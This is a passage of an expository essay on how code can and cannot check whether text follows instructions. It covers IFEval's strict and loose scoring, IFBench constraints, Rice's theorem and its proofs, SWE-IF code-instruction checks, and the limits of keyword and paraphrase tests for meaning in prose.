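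Even the check for commas assumes a script. The line `"," not in reply` looks for one character, but Arabic has its own comma, "،", and Chinese has "，", so a reply in either language can be full of commas and pass. Similarly, English Punkt doesn't recognise the Chinese full stop, "。", as the end of a sentence.

Some constraints don't translate. "Use only capital letters" means nothing in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, because their scripts have no capitals. "Write without katakana", which rules out one of the Japanese scripts, has no English equivalent. A multilingual benchmark therefore needs constraints and checkers designed for each language, with help from people who speak it.

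### Strict and loose scoring

The strict score that Zhou and colleagues report applies each checker to the reply as it stands. The loose score applies it to several cleaned-up versions of the reply, and the reply passes if any version does:

followed_loose(y, c) = followed(T₁(y), c) or followed(T₂(y), c) or … or followed(T₈(y), c)

Here y is the reply, c is the constraint, and each T produces one version of the reply. Three clean-ups can each be on or off: removing formatting marks such as asterisks, dropping the first line, and dropping the last line. This gives 2³ = 8 versions, including the unchanged reply.

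The email with "P.S. I do like the cake" in bold, for example, fails the strict check but passes the loose one, which removes the asterisks. But the scoring script from Google Research (2024) removes only asterisks, so the email would fail both checks if the model had used underscores, which also mark emphasis in Markdown.

Because the unchanged reply is one of the eight versions, every reply that passes the strict check also passes the loose one. Loose scoring can therefore only turn failures into passes, which can correct false failures but also create false passes. For GPT-4 in 2023, it raised the measured share of instructions followed from 83.6% to 85.4%. That rise doesn't show how many of the extra passes were deserved.

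The loose rule can go wrong with word limits. One IFEval prompt is a request for a short blog post about a trip to Japan in less than 300 words. Suppose a model writes three paragraphs of 60, 200 and 70 words.

| Version of the post | Words | Under 300? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 330 | no |
| First line dropped | 270 | yes |
| Last line dropped | 260 | yes |
| First and last lines dropped | 200 | yes |

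The post passes even though it is 30 words over the limit. Zhou and colleagues meant to skip openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but the code drops everything before the first line break, which in this post is the whole first paragraph. That paragraph could be any length and the post would still pass, because the other two total 270 words. A single-paragraph post over the limit would fail, because dropping its only line leaves nothing and the script ignores empty versions.

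Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can pass replies that break a word limit, and they present it as a complement to the strict score. Loose scoring can also pass replies that break a ban on a character. A reply that opens with the line "Sure, here it is:" breaks an instruction to use no commas anywhere, but loose scoring removes that line and passes the reply.

The script also selects a version separately for each constraint. Suppose the Japan prompt had also asked for quotation marks around the whole post. The 330-word post could pass the quotation check unchanged and the length check with its first line removed, even though no single version satisfies both.

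### Formal-looking constraints in IFBench

Loose scores are also common for IFBench, a newer benchmark. Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI generally report them, as does Liquid AI in its own tests. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench because models had become good at IFEval's 25 instruction types but not equally good at unfamiliar ones. The researchers collected ideas from people who use language models, wrote others themselves, and kept those they could easily check with a Python function. IFBench has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts.

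Many of these are plainly properties of form, such as "The output should not contain any whitespace" or a requirement to nest brackets at least five levels deep. Others only look formal. EvalScope's *IFBench* documentation lists a syllable counter and spaCy, a library for analysing grammar, among the software that the checks need.

The table below lists four of the constraints, each with a simple predicate that a program could compute and two texts that the predicate gets wrong. Where IFBench leaves the number open, the table uses three.

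| Constraint | Simple predicate | False pass | False failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention at least three different person names | three different words from a list of common English first names | "April, May and June were wet." | "Nkechi, Xiuying and Oddný arrived." |
| Include at least three pronouns | three words from a list of personal pronouns, ignoring capitals | "The US mine closed after World War I." | "Whoever finished helped everyone with everything." |
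| Every third word must be in French | every third word is a headword in a French dictionary | "We felt pain after our chat." | "The children mangeaient their soup lentement." |
| Keep a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences | twice as many sentences end in a full stop as in a question mark | "Sit down. Close the door. Are you cold?" | "Dr. Lee was late. She apologised. Why?" |

A longer list of names would include Nkechi, but the checker would still count the month "May" as a name. To exclude the month, a program has to use the rest of the sentence. A trained tool such as spaCy can do this, but it makes statistical errors that nobody can predict by reading the checker's code.

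The pronoun predicate matches "US", "mine" and "I" in a sentence that has no pronouns. A program that labels each word's part of speech would probably avoid that mistake. It would still need a convention for "her" in "her kettle", which some grammars call a pronoun and others call a determiner.

In the French example, "pain" and "chat" are used as English words, but they are also French for "bread" and "cat". The spelling is the same in both languages, so a test of each word on its own can't determine which language is meant. The false failure happens because "mangeaient" ("were eating") is a form of "manger", and dictionaries list verbs under the infinitive. The constraint also depends on how words are counted. "Aujourd'hui" ("today") is one word when a program splits at whitespace and two under IFEval's rule, which shifts the position of every word after it.

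The ratio predicate passes two commands and a question, although a command is not a declarative sentence. If the program treats every full stop as the end of a sentence, it counts three statements and one question in the text about Dr. Lee, so that text fails. A better sentence splitter would fix this error but would still count commands as statements. To classify "You're leaving?", the program would also need a rule for whether word order or the question mark determines the sentence type.

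Some other constraints in IFBench go further beyond form. One requires every section to begin with a thesis statement in italics. Code can check the italics, but whether the sentence states a thesis depends on its meaning. Another asks for the European capitals north of 45 degrees in order of latitude. This is a matter of fact, which code can check only against a list of the right answers.

These differences affect how much a wrong convention matters. Two reasonable rules for counting English words lead to different results only when a text is close to the word limit. A check for names, pronouns or French words can be wrong even when a text is far from any limit, because it tests for something other than what the instruction asks for.

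### Changing the instruction to fit the predicate

A developer can narrow the gap by improving the predicate or by rewriting the instruction to describe what the predicate checks. IFEval often does the second. One of its instructions asks for a number of paragraphs separated by a row of three asterisks, so the checker can split the text at the asterisks without needing a definition of a paragraph. IFBench has a constraint to copy the words between two positions in the prompt, and it specifies that the positions are "word indices, split by whitespace", which is how the checker counts them.

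Rewriting the instruction to state the convention works well when the convention is short and the user doesn't mind it. The shop could add that contractions count as one word and still be asking for the short email it wants. But a person who asks for three paragraphs rarely wants rows of asterisks between them. If IFBench gave the model a list of 50 first names to choose from, the check for names would become exact, apart from words like "May" that aren't always names. It would then measure whether a model can use words from a list, which is a different skill from putting people into a story.

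Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark concentrates on variants of constraints that they could implement, and that some of these may seem unnatural or contrived. A high score on such a benchmark is good evidence that a model can follow exact, explicit rules, but weaker evidence that it can follow the instructions people actually write, which usually leave the conventions out.

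## Rice's theorem and outputs that are programs

People often ask language models for programs, and a programming language settles most of the conventions that English leaves open. The definition of Python fixes what counts as an `if` statement and what each program does when it runs. Suppose the shop asks a model for a Python function that

- has no line longer than 79 characters,
- contains no `if` statement, and
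- puts every list of prices in ascending order.

None of these requirements has borderline cases. Code can check the first two, but no code can check the third for every program that a model might write. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

### The statement of the theorem

Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial extensional property of programs in a general-purpose language is undecidable.

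A program computes a function, which pairs each input with the program's output. If the program runs forever on some input, the function has no value there. A property of programs is **extensional** if any two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. In symbols, let φₑ be the function that program e computes. A set P of programs is extensional if, whenever φₑ = φ_d, e is in P exactly when d is in P.

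"Contains an `if` statement" is not extensional. A program that finds the larger of two numbers with an `if` statement computes the same function as one that uses `return max(a, b)`. "Halts on every input" is extensional, because it depends only on whether the function is defined for every input.

A property is **non-trivial** if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The property "computes the same function as some Python program" is trivial for Python programs because they all have it, so a checker can always answer yes.

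A language is **general-purpose**, or Turing-complete, if its programs can simulate any other program. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) lists Python, C and Java as examples, along with the typesetting system TeX and the game Minecraft.

| Property of a program | Extensional? | Non-trivial? | Can one checker decide it for all programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an `if` statement | no | yes | yes |
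| Halts on every input | yes | yes | no |
| Sorts every list | yes | yes | no |
| Never returns a text with a comma | yes | yes | no |
| Computes the same function as some program | yes | no | yes |

If the output is a program that generates replies, even the property "never returns a reply with a comma" is undecidable, because it depends on every reply the program could generate.

### The proof

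The proof relies on Turing's result that no checker can tell, for every program and input, whether the program halts. To see why that is true, suppose that somebody has written such a checker, `halts(e, x)`. It would then be possible to write this program:

```
def contrary(e):
    if halts(e, e):
        while True: pass
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop. `halts` is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

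Rice's theorem follows by reduction, which means showing that a checker for some other property would also solve the halting problem. For "sorts every list", the steps are:

1. Suppose that a checker `sorts_every_list` always halts and is always right.
2. Take any program e and any input x.
3. Write a new program t, without running it. Here `run` executes e on x and throws away whatever it outputs.

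```
def t(xs):
    run(e, x)
    return sorted(xs)
```

4. If e halts on x, t goes on to its second line and sorts whatever list it received. If e runs forever on x, t never reaches the second line and returns nothing for any list.
5. So t sorts every list exactly when e halts on x, and `sorts_every_list(t)` would reveal whether e halts on x. Turing's result rules this out, so the checker in step 1 can't exist.

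The same argument works for other properties if we replace `sorted` with a program k that has the property. A program that never halts must lack the property, because t behaves like such a program when e runs forever. But a program that never halts has the property "never returns a text with a comma", because it returns nothing. In that case, k should be a program that lacks the property, such as one that always returns a comma. Then t has the property exactly when e runs forever, so code that checks the property would still solve the halting problem.

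The proof uses every condition in the theorem. Non-triviality guarantees that a suitable k exists. Extensionality means t and k must get the same verdict when they compute the same function, even though their texts differ. The language must be general-purpose so that t can run an arbitrary e.

A second proof constructs a program that defeats a given checker. It depends on the fact that a program can obtain its own text:

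```
def p(xs):
    if sorts_every_list(text_of_p):
        return []
    return sorted(xs)
```

The program p returns an empty list for every input if the checker approves it, and sorts every list if the checker rejects it. *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (2007) works through a general form of this argument with real programs in C. According to *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), Rice's original proof also used this kind of self-reference. The 2026 paper's proof instead uses Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions.

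### What tests can establish

Programmers usually check a program's behaviour with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. The related Rice–Shapiro theorem describes how much such tests can establish.

By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, an extensional property can be semi-decidable only if a finite number of results is always enough to establish it. More exactly, if a program has the property, there must be a finite set of inputs such that any program with the same outputs on those inputs also has the property, whatever it does on other inputs. Informally, this is because the only general way to learn what a program computes is to run it, and a checker can obtain only finitely many results in a finite time.

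"Returns 0 on some input" meets this condition, because a single 0 establishes it. A checker can run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on, and answer yes when a 0 appears.

"Sorts every list" doesn't meet the condition. Suppose that 1,000 test lists were enough. A program could store the right answers for those 1,000 lists and return an empty list for everything else. It would pass every test without being able to sort. A more realistic mistake is this one:

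```
def f(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

This function passes tests on `[3, 1, 2]`, `[5, -1]` and the empty list, but no number of passed tests could prove that f sorts every list. It returns `[1, 2]` for `[2, 2, 1]` because converting a list to a set removes repeated values, and this one failure proves that f does not sort every list.

A wrong output refutes the claim that a program sorts every list, but a program that is still running after ten minutes may return the sorted list a minute later. "Fails to sort some list" therefore isn't semi-decidable either. A program that never halts on any input has this property, so if the property were semi-decidable, then by the Rice–Shapiro theorem every program would have it, including those that sort correctly. For a program known to halt on every list, however, a checker that tries all lists in turn will eventually find an error if there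 is one.

Without a time limit, even a single unit test is undecidable, because "returns `[1, 2, 3]` for `[3, 1, 2]`" is extensional and non-trivial. Programmers get around this by setting one. Code can decide whether a program returns the right list within ten seconds, but that property is not extensional, because a slow program may fail although it computes the same function as a fast one that passes.

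### SWE-IF and VeriCode

Instructions to write code often specify both the program's text and its behaviour. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that checks the two separately. Its example is a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number and uses a `for` loop. A recursive version without a loop passes the unit tests but violates the instruction. Since the recursive and looping versions compute the same function, "uses a `for` loop" is not an extensional property, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent code from checking it.

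The instructions in SWE-IF come from VeriCode, a set of 30 that the researchers compiled, each with a deterministic checker.

| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding style | 9 | no line longer than a set number of characters |
| Logic and code patterns | 9 | at most a set number of branches in each function |
| Documentation | 6 | descriptions of functions in a standard format |
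| Error handling | 4 | use the name `OSError` instead of its older aliases |
| Libraries | 2 | use the `pathlib` library to work with files |

For 27 of the 30, the checker runs Ruff, a linter, which inspects a program's text without running it. Zhong and colleagues started with over 800 Ruff rules, merged overlapping ones, and dropped any that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed over 90% of the time with no loss in correctness.

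These checkers have the same limits as other checks on form. Ruff can check that a function has a description in the right format, but a well-formatted description of a different function would also pass. A limit on branches is a checkable proxy for readability, the property people want. The researchers say their deterministic checks can't cover requirements such as maintainability and elegance.

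Unit test results can depend on how a program is written as well as on what it does. Some tests replace Python's `open` function with a fake version so they can run without a real file. A program that follows an instruction to use `pathlib` bypasses the fake version, looks for the real file and fails the test, although it would work in normal use. The notes in VeriCode warn about this case.

The researchers added five VeriCode instructions to each of 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems from existing benchmarks with unit tests, then tested 31 models, all from 2025 or earlier. None of the instructions asked for a change in what the program computes, but adding them led to more incorrect programs. On the practical tasks, the share of programs that passed their unit tests fell by an average of 5.76%, relative to the original score, when models received all five instructions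 at once. It fell by 9.31% when they received the instructions one at a time and revised their code after each. With all five at once, the best model followed every instruction in 46.75% of the practical tasks and 40.95% of the contest problems.

Zhong and colleagues also compared these scores with human preferences. They used ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers, whose coding section has more than 800,000 votes. For each model they calculated

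score = α × IF + (1 − α) × Func

where IF is the share of tasks in which the model followed a single added instruction, Func is the share of original problems it solved correctly, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. On the practical tasks, the score correlated best with the ratings at α = 0.4. When the researchers compared only the order of the models, the best weight was 0.7. A mixture also worked best for the contest problems. If only one measure was used, instruction following matched the voters' ranking better on the practical tasks, and correctness did so on the contest problems.

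The mixture was almost certain to show some advantage, because the researchers chose α to give the highest correlation on the same models. The choices included 0 and 1, so the best mixture could not do worse than either measure alone. The evidence is therefore the size of the gain, which they describe as a clear margin. But the comparison covers at most 30 models, and the voters were judging answers to other requests. Models that follow linter rules well may also be better at following instructions in general. The result is good evidence that unit tests miss something voters care about, but weaker evidence that voters care about line lengths or branches.

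### Useful checkers despite the theorem

Rice's theorem shows that no checker for program behaviour can handle every program, always halt, always answer yes or no, and always be right. A developer can still build a useful checker by giving up one of these requirements.

**Answering "unknown".** Static analysis tries to establish what a program does without running it. An analyser is sound if it approves only programs that really have the property. When it can't establish the property, it answers "unknown" or issues a warning. The following function is safe, but a simple analyser that looks for division by zero would warn about it:

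```
def share(total, n):   # n is a whole number from -3 to 3
    d = n * n + 1
    return total / d
```

Suppose that the analyser keeps track of only the smallest and largest possible value of each variable.

1. It starts with n between −3 and 3.
2. To find the range of `n * n`, it multiplies one range by the other. The smallest product is −3 × 3 = −9 and the largest is 3 × 3 = 9.
3. It adds 1, so d lies between −8 and 10.
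4. This range includes 0, so it warns of a possible division by zero.

In fact, d can only be 1, 2, 5 or 10. The mistake comes from step 2, where the analyser treats the two copies of n as if they could differ. A special rule for squares would fix this, giving a range of 0 to 9 for `n * n` and 1 to 10 for d. But the rule wouldn't help with `d = n * (n + 1) + 1`, where the analyser would compute a range of −11 to 13 although the only possible values are 1, 3, 7 and 13.

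For extensional properties, no finite number of such fixes is enough. Suppose a sound checker for "sorts every list" wrongly rejected only finitely many correct programs. Its developers could list those programs as exceptions and have a perfect checker, which Rice's theorem rules out. The checker must therefore reject infinitely many correct programs. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, proved something stronger: for every function that programs can compute, such a checker rejects at least one program that computes it. A rejection alone therefore shows nothing certain about what the program does. The theorem doesn't establish how often correct programs are rejected among those that people or models write, and many of the wrongly rejected programs may be very strange.

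**Rejecting some good programs.** Type systems make caution part of the language. Consider this piece of TypeScript, where n is a number:

```
if (n * n < 0) {
    parseInt(5);
}
```

The square of a number is never negative, so the middle line never runs. The compiler still rejects the program, because `parseInt` takes text and 5 is a number. Programmers accept this because the same rule catches many real mistakes before a program runs. Whether a program passes a type checker depends on how it is written, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that question.

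Suppose a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, and doesn't let functions call themselves. Every program in it halts, so "halts on every input" is trivial. Other questions remain undecidable, such as whether a program returns 0 on some input. For any program e and input x, one can write a program in this language that takes a number n, simulates e on x for n steps, and returns 0 if e has stopped and 1 if it hasn't. This program returns 0 on some input exactly when e halts on x, so an algorithm that could answer the question for every program in the language would also solve the halting problem.

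Regular expressions are restricted enough that code can check their behaviour exactly. Given two of them, code can combine their automata to find out whether any text matches one but not the other. So if an instruction asks for a simpler regular expression that matches the same texts as an old one, a checker can give a definite answer.

A finite set of tests can prove that a program sorts, if the program is suitably restricted. Suppose a program for lists of ten items only compares fixed pairs of positions, in a fixed order, and swaps the two items if they are in the wrong order. By the zero-one principle, if it sorts every ten-item list of 0s and 1s, it sorts every ten-item list. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists of 0s and 1s to test, so passing all 1,024 tests proves that the program sorts any list of ten items.

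**Limiting the inputs.** Suppose the shop wants a function that takes a delivery date and returns the last day for a refund. There are 36,525 dates from 2000 to 2099, and a computer can quickly test them all, with a time limit for each. But a function of two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test.

*A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, by Hemaspaandra and Rothe, studies Boolean circuits, which take a fixed number of 0s and 1s and return a 0 or a 1. Code can decide any question about how many inputs make a circuit return 1 by trying every input. But the paper shows that every non-trivial question of this kind is at least as hard as a class of problems closely tied to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, and if they do, some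 of these questions have no fast general method.

A developer can also ask whoever writes a program to supply a formal proof that it is correct. Checking the proof is easier than checking the program directly.

### The limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns a single checker for all programs, so it doesn't make any particular program impossible to understand. Anyone who knows Python can see that a function consisting of `return sorted(xs)` sorts its input. For any one program, a correct checker always exists, because either a checker that always answers yes or one that always answers no is right, although people may not know which. The theorem also doesn't prevent a checker from being right about every program in a benchmark.

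Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, and if a program running without outside input returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever. Code can therefore decide, in principle, whether such a program halts on a given computer. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so waiting for a repeat is rarely practical.

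The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written or how long it runs. Hemaspaandra and Rothe give the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which a checker can decide by running the program for seven steps. Some properties outside the theorem are still undecidable. Asperti's *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (2008) showed that no program can decide, or even semi-decide, whether a program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

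The program t from the proof of Rice's theorem shows why no checker can decide whether a program runs in polynomial time. Before sorting, t runs e on x. If e halts, this takes the same number of steps however long the list is, so t still runs in polynomial time. If e doesn't halt, t never finishes. A checker for polynomial running time would therefore solve the halting problem.

Baldan and colleagues generalised this to other properties that depend on how a program computes its results. For example, insertion sort and merge sort compute the same function, but on a list of n items insertion sort can take time proportional to n², while merge sort takes time proportional to n log n. They proved that no checker can decide which programs sort in time proportional to n log n. A sound checker for running times that grow at least as fast as n³ would have to reject even some programs whose running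 time grows exponentially.

They also considered statements about a program's variables, such as "2x − 3y = 1 whenever the program reaches this line". Non-trivial statements of this kind are undecidable even in a tiny language that can only set a variable to zero, to another variable's value, or to that value plus one, and test whether two values are equal.

Their theorem has two main conditions. The first is, roughly, that some of a program's inputs can be fixed in advance, even if another program calculates their values, without changing the aspect of its behaviour being studied. The second is that an interpreter can run any other program while preserving that aspect. Whether running time meets the second condition depends on the type of computer. Turing machines with one tape have such an interpreter, but those with several tapes seem not to. The theorem doesn't apply to the number of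 different variables a program uses during a run, because that fails the first condition.

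## Meaning in ordinary prose and the limits of the comparison with Rice's theorem

Many different programs can compute one function, and many different texts can share one meaning. "Your kettle arrived broken" and "The kettle was already broken when it reached you" are different strings, but a customer learns the same thing from both. The comparison provides a useful test for telling form from meaning. But the proof of Rice's theorem, which relies on the many-to-one relation between programs and functions, doesn't carry over to essays or emails, so the theorem doesn't show that code can't check the meaning of prose.

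### The paraphrase test

A property of programs is extensional if, whenever two programs compute the same function, both have it or both lack it. For prose, we can replace "compute the same function" with "mean the same". We write y ≈ y′ when y′ is a faithful paraphrase of y, so that both texts state and imply the same things to a competent reader in the same situation. A constraint passes the paraphrase test if, whenever y ≈ y′, both texts satisfy it or both violate it.

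A property of meaning depends only on what the text states or implies, so a faithful paraphrase does not change whether the text has it. One faithful paraphrase that changes whether the text satisfies a constraint is enough to show that the constraint depends on form.

| Constraint on the kettle reply | Original wording | Faithful paraphrase | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 120 to 150 words | "We will refund you", in a reply of 150 words | "We will give you your money back" | yes, the reply now has 153 words |
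| (b) no commas | "On Monday we will refund you." | "On Monday, we will refund you." | yes |
| (c) apologise without admitting fault | "I am sorry that your kettle arrived broken." | "I'm sorry your kettle was broken when it arrived." | no |

Constraint (d), the correct refund deadline, also passes the test, because a faithful paraphrase gives the same date. So the test doesn't separate meaning from fact.

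The paraphrase test doesn't separate easy checks from hard ones either. "Apologise in fewer than 20 words" fails the test because a paraphrase can be longer, but a checker would still have to recognise an apology. The instruction combines a property of form with a property of meaning, so it makes sense to split it in two before applying the test.

### Quine's objection

The test depends on the existence of faithful paraphrases, and the philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone had explained what they are. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) discussed statements that seem analytic (true by meaning alone), such as "No bachelor is married". Replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns this into a logical truth. But that explanation relies on synonymy, which Quine called "no less in need of clarification than analyticity itself".

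The objection causes trouble for constraint (c). Compare "We are sorry that your kettle arrived broken" with "We regret that your kettle arrived broken". Some readers will take both as the same apology, and others will think the writer of the second avoids apologising. If the two are paraphrases, (c) fails the test. We could reply that they aren't paraphrases because only one is an apology, but then we have used our verdict on (c) to decide which texts mean the same, so we can't learn anything new about (c) from the test.

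Two programs either compute the same function or they don't, although no checker can determine which in every case. People can tell in seconds whether most pairs of sentences mean the same thing, but nobody has a definition of "same meaning" that settles the remaining pairs.

Quine later worked with a weaker notion. The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains that the stimulus meaning of a sentence for a speaker depends on which stimulations would prompt the speaker to assent to it. Two sentences are socially stimulus-synonymous if their stimulus meanings match for nearly everyone who speaks the language. We can similarly count two of the shop's email replies as paraphrases if nearly all competent readers would draw the same conclusions from them about whether the shop apologised, what it promised and who caused the damage.

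That is good enough for sorting constraints. To show that "no commas" is a property of form, we need only one undisputed pair of paraphrases in which one text has a comma and the other doesn't. A sentence with and without the comma after "On Monday" is such a pair. The claim that (c) survives every paraphrase is less certain, because it depends on how far readers agree about which texts are paraphrases.

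### Why the theorem does not carry over

The proof of Rice's theorem builds programs that run an arbitrary program e, but an email can't run anything. The shop could write "If program e halts, then we packed your kettle badly", but this conditional admission means the same thing whether or not e halts, so the customer can understand it without knowing whether e halts.

A more contrived email could define a code word: "Below, 'blue' means 'we were at fault' if program e halts, and 'good morning' if it doesn't. Blue." A property of meaning depends on what a text conveys to a competent reader. If no reader can tell whether e halts, the email conveys only that conditional, though one might argue that it admits fault exactly when e halts.

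Length is another difference. Replies of up to 150 words are finite in number, whereas Rice's theorem is about infinitely many programs.

The readers who settle such questions are finite too. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. Fox argues that quantum mechanics appears to govern every physical system, that quantum computers can simulate quantum systems, and that ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, although they may need exponentially more time. Fox applies the thesis to intelligent machines, but it applies equally to a panel of five people who read a reply and vote within an hour on whether it admits fault. If the thesis is true, some program could in principle reproduce the panel's verdicts, or their probabilities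 if the panel sometimes changes its mind. Nobody can build such a simulation, and the thesis is a well-supported belief about physics rather than a theorem, but it gives a reason to think that whether a reply admits fault is decidable.

The shop usually lacks a specification. Suppose the reply includes "We have since changed our boxes". The shop's lawyer may call that an admission, while the customer may see it as a courtesy. More computing power won't settle this, because the instruction doesn't specify whose reading counts. The shop could rewrite the instruction as "do not state or imply that anything we did or failed to do caused the damage". This would settle some cases, but people could still disagree about what a sentence implies.

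### Fox on the traits of machines

Fox was responding to a 2021 paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine would harm humans. Fox calls any set of Turing machines a "trait". A trait is semantic if it is extensional and syntactic otherwise, so Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits.

Fox argues that many of the traits people want from machines are syntactic in this sense. One example is an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that chooses well but too slowly will send the bus over the cliff, so Fox thinks a moral machine has to be reasonably fast. A trait that includes a speed limit is not semantic, because a slower program can compute the same function. In another example, a machine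 that is supposed to keep a secret might write it in memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would match those of a machine that never wrote the secret down, but anyone watching its memory could read the secret.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't cover such traits, but a trait outside the theorem can still be undecidable, as running in polynomial time is. Fox also proves that a non-empty semantic trait stays undecidable when a finite, non-zero number of machines is added to it.

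Fox points out that nobody has defined "intelligent" or "moral" precisely enough to prove either trait decidable or undecidable. This part of the argument applies best to prose, where "admits fault" also lacks a precise enough definition.

### Undecidable questions in prose

A constraint on prose is undecidable when it requires mathematical claims to be true or arguments to be logically valid. English can express every sentence of arithmetic, and for any program e and input x, some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when e never halts on x.

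Suppose a checker returned yes for exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, even if it ran forever on some false ones. We could then find out whether a program e halts on an input x by running e on x and, at the same time, running the checker on the sentence that e never halts on x. Either e would halt or the checker would return yes, so we would have solved the halting problem. The halting problem is undecidable, so the set of true arithmetical sentences is not even semi-decidable.

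In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proved the stronger result that no formula of arithmetic can define this set. We can give each sentence a code number. If a formula True(n) held for exactly the code numbers of true sentences, we could construct a sentence equivalent to "True does not hold for this sentence's code number". That sentence would be true exactly when it was not true, which is a contradiction.

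An essay's meaning can be perfectly clear in these cases. A reader can understand "this program never stops" but have no way to find out whether it is true. With a length limit, a finite list of all the true sentences exists in principle, but a panel could not compile it just by reading, although it could compile the list of apologies that way.

An instruction such as "make sure that the conclusion follows from the premises" presents a milder form of the difficulty. English can express every first-order argument, and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that validity in first-order logic is not decidable, although it is semi-decidable.

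Code can always decide whether an argument is valid if the argument is written in certain restricted kinds of English. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) studies five fragments of English built from fixed sentence templates. A conclusion follows from its premises exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion can't all be true, so a checker can decide validity by testing whether those sentences are consistent. The test is quick in the simplest fragment, which has sentences such as "Some non-artist is not a beekeeper". Adding transitive verbs, as in "Every carpenter admires some writer", makes the problem EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time of any checker grows faster than every fixed power of the text's length. The problem for the hardest fragment is complete for NEXPTIME, a class that contains EXPTIME.

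Small changes in grammar can make it much harder to decide whether a set of sentences can all be true together. *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* reports that this problem stays fairly easy when only transitive verbs are added to the traditional syllogistic, which has no subjects like "non-artist", but becomes EXPTIME-complete when relative clauses are added too.

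### Keyword checks for an apology

Since nobody has a program that recognises admissions of fault, a developer might use a proxy and look for telling words. Here is a simple version:

```
def check(reply):
    r = reply.lower()
    apology = "sorry" in r or "apolog" in r
    blame = any(w in r for w in ["fault", "mistake", "blame"])
    return apology and not blame
```

The table compares its verdicts with those of a competent reader who knows that the customer complained about a broken kettle.

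| Source of the error | Reply | Code | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | "We are sorry that your kettle arrived broken." | pass | pass |
| negation | "We are sorry about your kettle, but this was not our fault." | fail | pass |
| negation | "We are not sorry." | pass | fail |
| quotation | "You wrote that this was 'our fault'. We are sorry that your kettle arrived broken." | fail | pass |
| quotation | "Our handbook tells us to write 'we are sorry'. Your refund is on its way." | pass | fail |
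| irony | "We are so sorry that kettles break when people drop them." | pass | fail |
| implication | "We are sorry. Next time we will remember the padding." | pass | fail |

The developer could patch some of these. One patch would ignore "fault" when "not" comes shortly before it, but then the checker would accept "We are sorry. This was not the courier's fault but ours." Another would ignore anything inside quotation marks, but then it would accept "We are sorry. This was, as you put it, 'our fault'."

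It is harder to patch a checker to catch irony and implication, because they need no special words. Whether a sentence counts as an admission can also depend on the customer's email. "Next time we will use a bigger box" sounds like an admission if the customer wrote only about the damage. If she also asked for room in the parcel for a greetings card, the same sentence may just be answering that request. A program that is given only the reply has to return the same result in both cases.

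The paraphrase test shows why keyword checks are bound to make mistakes here. If two texts mean the same, either both admit fault or neither does. The code fails "We are sorry about your kettle, but this was not our fault" and passes "We are sorry about your kettle, but we did not cause this". These mean the same, so the code must be wrong about one of them. Any proxy for a property of meaning makes this kind of mistake if its verdict changes under a faithful paraphrase.

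### Whether form is enough for meaning

Language models learn mostly from text, although they don't work from a list of forbidden words. People disagree about whether a system can learn meaning from text, and the dispute is older than language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding any Chinese. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in 1990 Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

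Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they define form as anything observable about language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the speakers. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that if the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't understand them because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning.

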